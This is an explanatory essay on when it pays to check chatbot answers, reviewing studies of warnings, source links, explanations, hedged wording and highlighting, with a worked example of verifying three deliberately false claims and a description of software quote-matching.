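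How often the model errs matters less than people tend to assume, because the cost of a check and the size of the loss vary much more. A lawyer whose time is worth $60 an hour can look up a case in about a minute, which costs $1. If an invented case would lead to a $5,000 fine, as in *Mata*, looking it up is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is invented exceeds 1 in 5,000. A model that invented one case in 1,000 would be a great improvement on the ChatGPT of 2023, but lawyers would still need to check its citations. Someone settling an argument about a film could sensibly accept an unchecked answer from a model that was wrong one time in ten.

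## Warnings, source links and other attempts to make people check

A company that offers a chatbot can encourage checking by reminding people that answers may be wrong, or by making wrong answers easier to spot. Blanchard and colleagues compared 18 studies of how people respond to AI output, most of which tested such a remedy. General reminders are among the easiest remedies to add and have the weakest record. Even when a remedy reduces reliance on wrong answers, people may be rejecting more advice overall, right or wrong.

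### Warnings that apply to every answer

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested whether a general warning made 186 fourth-year medical students more skeptical. Each student read three cases, chose between two diagnoses for each, and then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students who saw ChatGPT's usual warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

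This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The students mostly ignored the chatbot, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. The data are also consistent with a true rate with the warning of anywhere from about 8% to 32%. The researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. The warning may still have affected students' thinking. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 51% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

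Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) studied false claims more directly in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most of them read a misleading article, written largely by ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. They then rated how far they agreed with statements on the subject. ChatGPT's short warning, placed after the article, changed neither their trust in AI nor the article's influence on them. A 174-word passage before the article, explaining why AI text can be biased or false, lowered their trust in AI in general, but the article still influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had not read the passage.

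In the second experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT invent experts and statistics. A longer passage about AI's faults again lowered trust, but its effect on the article's influence was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A 77-word correction after the article, which told readers that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, reduced the article's influence. But the correction was not significantly more effective than the passage, and only the two together brought readers' views close to those of people who had never seen the false claims.

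General distrust doesn't help a reader identify which statement to reject. One of the invented experts was a Professor Michael Roberts, who had supposedly presented research at a conference on economics and innovation. A reader who knows that chatbots invent experts still can't tell from the article whether Roberts exists. A specific correction gives readers that information, but only after someone has found the error.

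Training doesn't always make people catch errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

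Companies may also weaken their own warnings by advertising their chatbots as reliable. Blanchard and colleagues point out that such advertising invites customers to treat the answers as already checked. The warnings may still help a company in court, as they helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations and links give people material for verification. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both on 308 people, who answered eight difficult questions with two options each. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta gave the wrong answer to half of the questions. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the share of people who chose the same answer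 as the AI:

| Added to the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more often with the bare answer when it was wrong because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. With both, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the bare answer, but they also accepted the most right answers. The best format therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If r is the share of right answers, people's expected accuracy is

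links only: 31.8% + 41.6% × r

explanation and links: 23.1% + 56.8% × r

If people behaved the same way however often the chatbot was right, they would score higher with both explanations and links than with links alone once it was right more than 57% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would score 77% with both and 71% with links alone. Removing explanations from an accurate chatbot would therefore leave people worse off overall, unless each wrong answer did far more harm than a right one did good.

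Explanations helped less in another experiment, with 111 novice medical students. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Blanchard and colleagues attribute the benefit of links to easier checking, but this seems to be only part of the reason. Kim's participants opened a link on about a quarter of the questions that came with links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, those who had links but didn't open them 24%, and those without links 19.5%. Links thus raised accuracy on these questions by about eight points, and a little over half of that gain came from cases where somebody opened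 one. The rest may be chance, or the web addresses alone may have made people think again. Those who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with.

Of the people who opened a link, 63% still agreed with the wrong answer, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

Three of the AI's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would mean Brazil has roughly half of the continent's people. A contradiction like this can make people skeptical even without an outside source. People agreed with the contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve questions produced contradictions, so other features of those questions may explain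 part of the difference.

### Uncertain wording and highlighted passages

A hedge can make people more skeptical of a single answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on a model's answer after different opening phrases in *Relying on the Unreliable*. The rate was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap from 4% to 96% is too large to be chance.

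Hedges have weaker effects on longer answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked people medical questions and showed them answers from an AI that was right half the time. People could also use any other source. Those who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. In another group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". That group agreed with the AI 75% of the time and got 73% of the questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but it seems", had smaller overall effects, which were not statistically significant.

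The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was wrong. The improvement must have come from people being more cautious in general. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was wrong could presumably do better, because people would know which answers most needed checking.

Highlighting can direct attention to a single number in an answer. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 120 people use a search tool built on GPT-3 to compare the cargo space and length of pairs of SUVs. For some participants, the tool colored a figure red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the comparison where the model tended to make a mistake, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also colored likely figures green.

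The researchers also recorded what people did in between, which few studies of this kind do. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison at once, only 2 of 19 without highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, whether the first answer was right or wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. The highlighting therefore made people check more, mostly when the answer was wrong.

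The conditions were unusually favorable, however, because the researchers had supplied the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult comparison. People could therefore fix the error by asking the same tool again, whereas an ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake. A low probability is also an imperfect sign of error, since a model can give a false title a high probability or split its probability between two correct phrasings. Ibrahim and colleagues note that computing a language model's uncertainty reliably remains difficult.

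### Telling people where the AI tends to fail

Developers often know that a model does badly on certain kinds of question, even if they can't tell which answers are wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people this information as they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite photographs or identify birds. Some participants saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" on the types of case where the AI did worst.

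In this study, people with the AI and the notes were more accurate than people with no AI in two of the three tasks, but in none were they significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without notes. Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted information promising and credit the study with improvements across all three tasks, which is more than these results show. The notes helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers. The AI's errors had misled people about these birds, and the notes prevented most of the damage.

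For the hotel reviews, the notes made no significant difference on the cases they described. Yet there were only two possible answers, so anyone who knew the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. With about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested classification rather than generated text. A similar note for a chatbot might warn that it often gets page numbers wrong, but Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people check different kinds of content.

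### Making people answer first

Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. All three designs aim to reduce reliance on the AI by giving people time to form their own view, but none makes an outside source easier to consult.

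The three designs had similar effects, so the researchers combined their results. With these designs, people followed 48% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27% of those cases, up from 8% with immediate suggestions, but people with no AI found it in 49%.

Across all the meals, however, accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with the delays and 56% without them. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% with the delays. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy difficult thinking made significantly more fully correct replacements with the delays, while other people's improvement was not significant.

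### Rejected advice and lost time

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured the rejection of good advice for three remedies in one experiment. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. One group saw a reminder to verify the information, another saw improbable words highlighted, and a third got advice that argued for an answer without stating it. On the logic questions, people who had initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer at these rates:

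| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With reminder | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

The reminder produced the best balance, which is the strongest evidence for a general warning. But the improvement was barely significant (p = 0.04) in an experiment with many comparisons, and no remedy improved the balance for the jars. Participants also couldn't follow the reminder, because the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources, so any benefit must have come from thinking again.

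Highlighting made people 18 points less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was wrong and 14 points less likely when it was right. If those figures are accurate, highlighting prevents more switches to right answers than to wrong ones whenever the AI is right in more than about 56% of disagreements. The drop in switches to right answers was not statistically significant, so the true drop could be smaller. People who saw the highlighting also rated the AI as less accurate and less helpful.

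These measures also slow people down. On the jar questions, when the advice left the answer unstated, people spent nearly twice as long on it as on their first attempt. Links added much less time. In Kim's 2025 experiment, people took about 11 seconds longer with links than with a bare answer when the AI was right, and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong.

### Why cheap checks help, and when they don't

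People check more when checking is quick. If an undetected error wastes an hour, cutting a check from five minutes to ten seconds makes it worthwhile at error rates as low as 1 in 360 instead of 1 in 12. This helps explain why red numbers worked so well in the SUV experiment, where people could check by typing one more question. Payment and feedback instead give people more reason to catch an error.

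Links make an answer easier to check, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. When Theta was wrong, people rated their confidence in their own answer at 5.4 out of 7 if Theta's answer came with links and 4.9 if it didn't. One participant in *I'm Not Sure, But…* assumed the AI was right whenever a link's title agreed with it. In Yazan's experiment, too, people hardly ever opened the links supplied with the answers.

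An answer with links may even replace a better check, the reader's own search. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people without AI reported using their own internet search for 93% of the questions, while those who got AI answers with links and no hedges did so for 19%. The people without AI got more questions right (74% compared with 64%) and took less time. The result shows that adding sources to an answer can reduce the total amount of checking. It is not a reason to avoid chatbots altogether, because the AI in the study was wrong half the time, far more often than current chatbots usually are.

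### Checking one answer by hand

Imagine that a chatbot's answer about AI errors contains these three statements, all of them false:

- Kim and colleagues wrote that "clickable sources eliminate overreliance on wrong answers".
- Kıyak and colleagues showed in *Medical Education*, volume 60, pages 138–142, that a warning makes students less likely to follow ChatGPT.
- The Minnesota attorney general sued Wolf River Electric in April 2022 over deceptive solar sales.

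The quickest adequate way to check the quote is to open the paper and search for a few distinctive words, such as "eliminate overreliance". A short phrase works better than the full sentence because a line break in a PDF can make the search miss a real match. Here the search finds nothing because the quote is made up. If it did find a match, the reader would still need to compare the whole quote and read the sentences around it, in case the authors were describing a view they reject. This takes about a minute. Asking the chatbot whether the quote is real would be just as quick, but its answer would be very weak evidence.

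The reference passes the first test because the article exists and the journal, volume and pages are correct, but a reader who stopped there would miss the error. According to the abstract, students changed their diagnosis about equally often with and without the warning, which contradicts the chatbot's statement. Reading the abstract should take no more than two minutes, and it is enough here because the statement concerns the article's main result. To check a detail, such as how one group of students behaved, the reader would need the relevant passage in the full text.

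The best place to start checking the claim about Wolf River is the attorney general's press release from that month, which doesn't name the firm. Someone choosing a contractor could reasonably stop there, but someone about to publish the accusation should also call the attorney general's office, in case there was another lawsuit.

These checks take perhaps ten minutes in total. A reader with time for only one should check Wolf River first, because that error could cause someone else to lose a contract.

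### What software can check

Software can check a quote faster than a person can if it has the source text. It first removes differences that don't matter by making all quotation marks the same style, rejoining words that a line break has split and reducing every gap to a single space. It then searches the source for the quoted words as one continuous string. If the quote contains an ellipsis, the software searches for each part separately and confirms that the parts appear in the right order.

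The abstract of Kim's 2025 paper, for example, contains the words "increases reliance on both correct and incorrect responses". If a chatbot wrote "raises" instead of "increases", an exact search would fail. The software could look instead for the passage that needs the fewest changes to match the quote, and would find this one, which differs in one word out of eight. An invented sentence would usually need many more changes. A person should still check near matches, because one word can reverse the meaning, as when "less reliance" becomes "more reliance".

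This check would have caught the false quotes at Ars Technica, since Edwards had the text of Shambaugh's post. It would also have flagged the passage that Rosenbaum attributed to the wrong work by Meredith Broussard, because her words were not in the book he cited. A chatbot's developer could run the same check before showing an answer, and remove the quotation marks from anything that failed. If the chatbot could not open the page, it would have no text to compare and should not present a quote.

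Failing to find a quote in its source is stronger evidence of an error than failing to find a reference in a database, since a real paper may be missing from the database. If the software has the source's complete text and has read it correctly, a quote that doesn't appear there is almost certainly wrong. Quotes from scanned pages, translations and unrecorded remarks are still hard to check.

Exact matching can't establish whether a source supports a claim in the chatbot's own words. Software can make that check quicker by displaying the most relevant passage next to the claim, so the reader can read one paragraph instead of a whole page. It can also check whether the cited page names the person or firm. In the Wolf River case, that search would have flagged the attorney general's press release but passed the *Star Tribune* article, which names the firm, so somebody would still have had to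 read the article.
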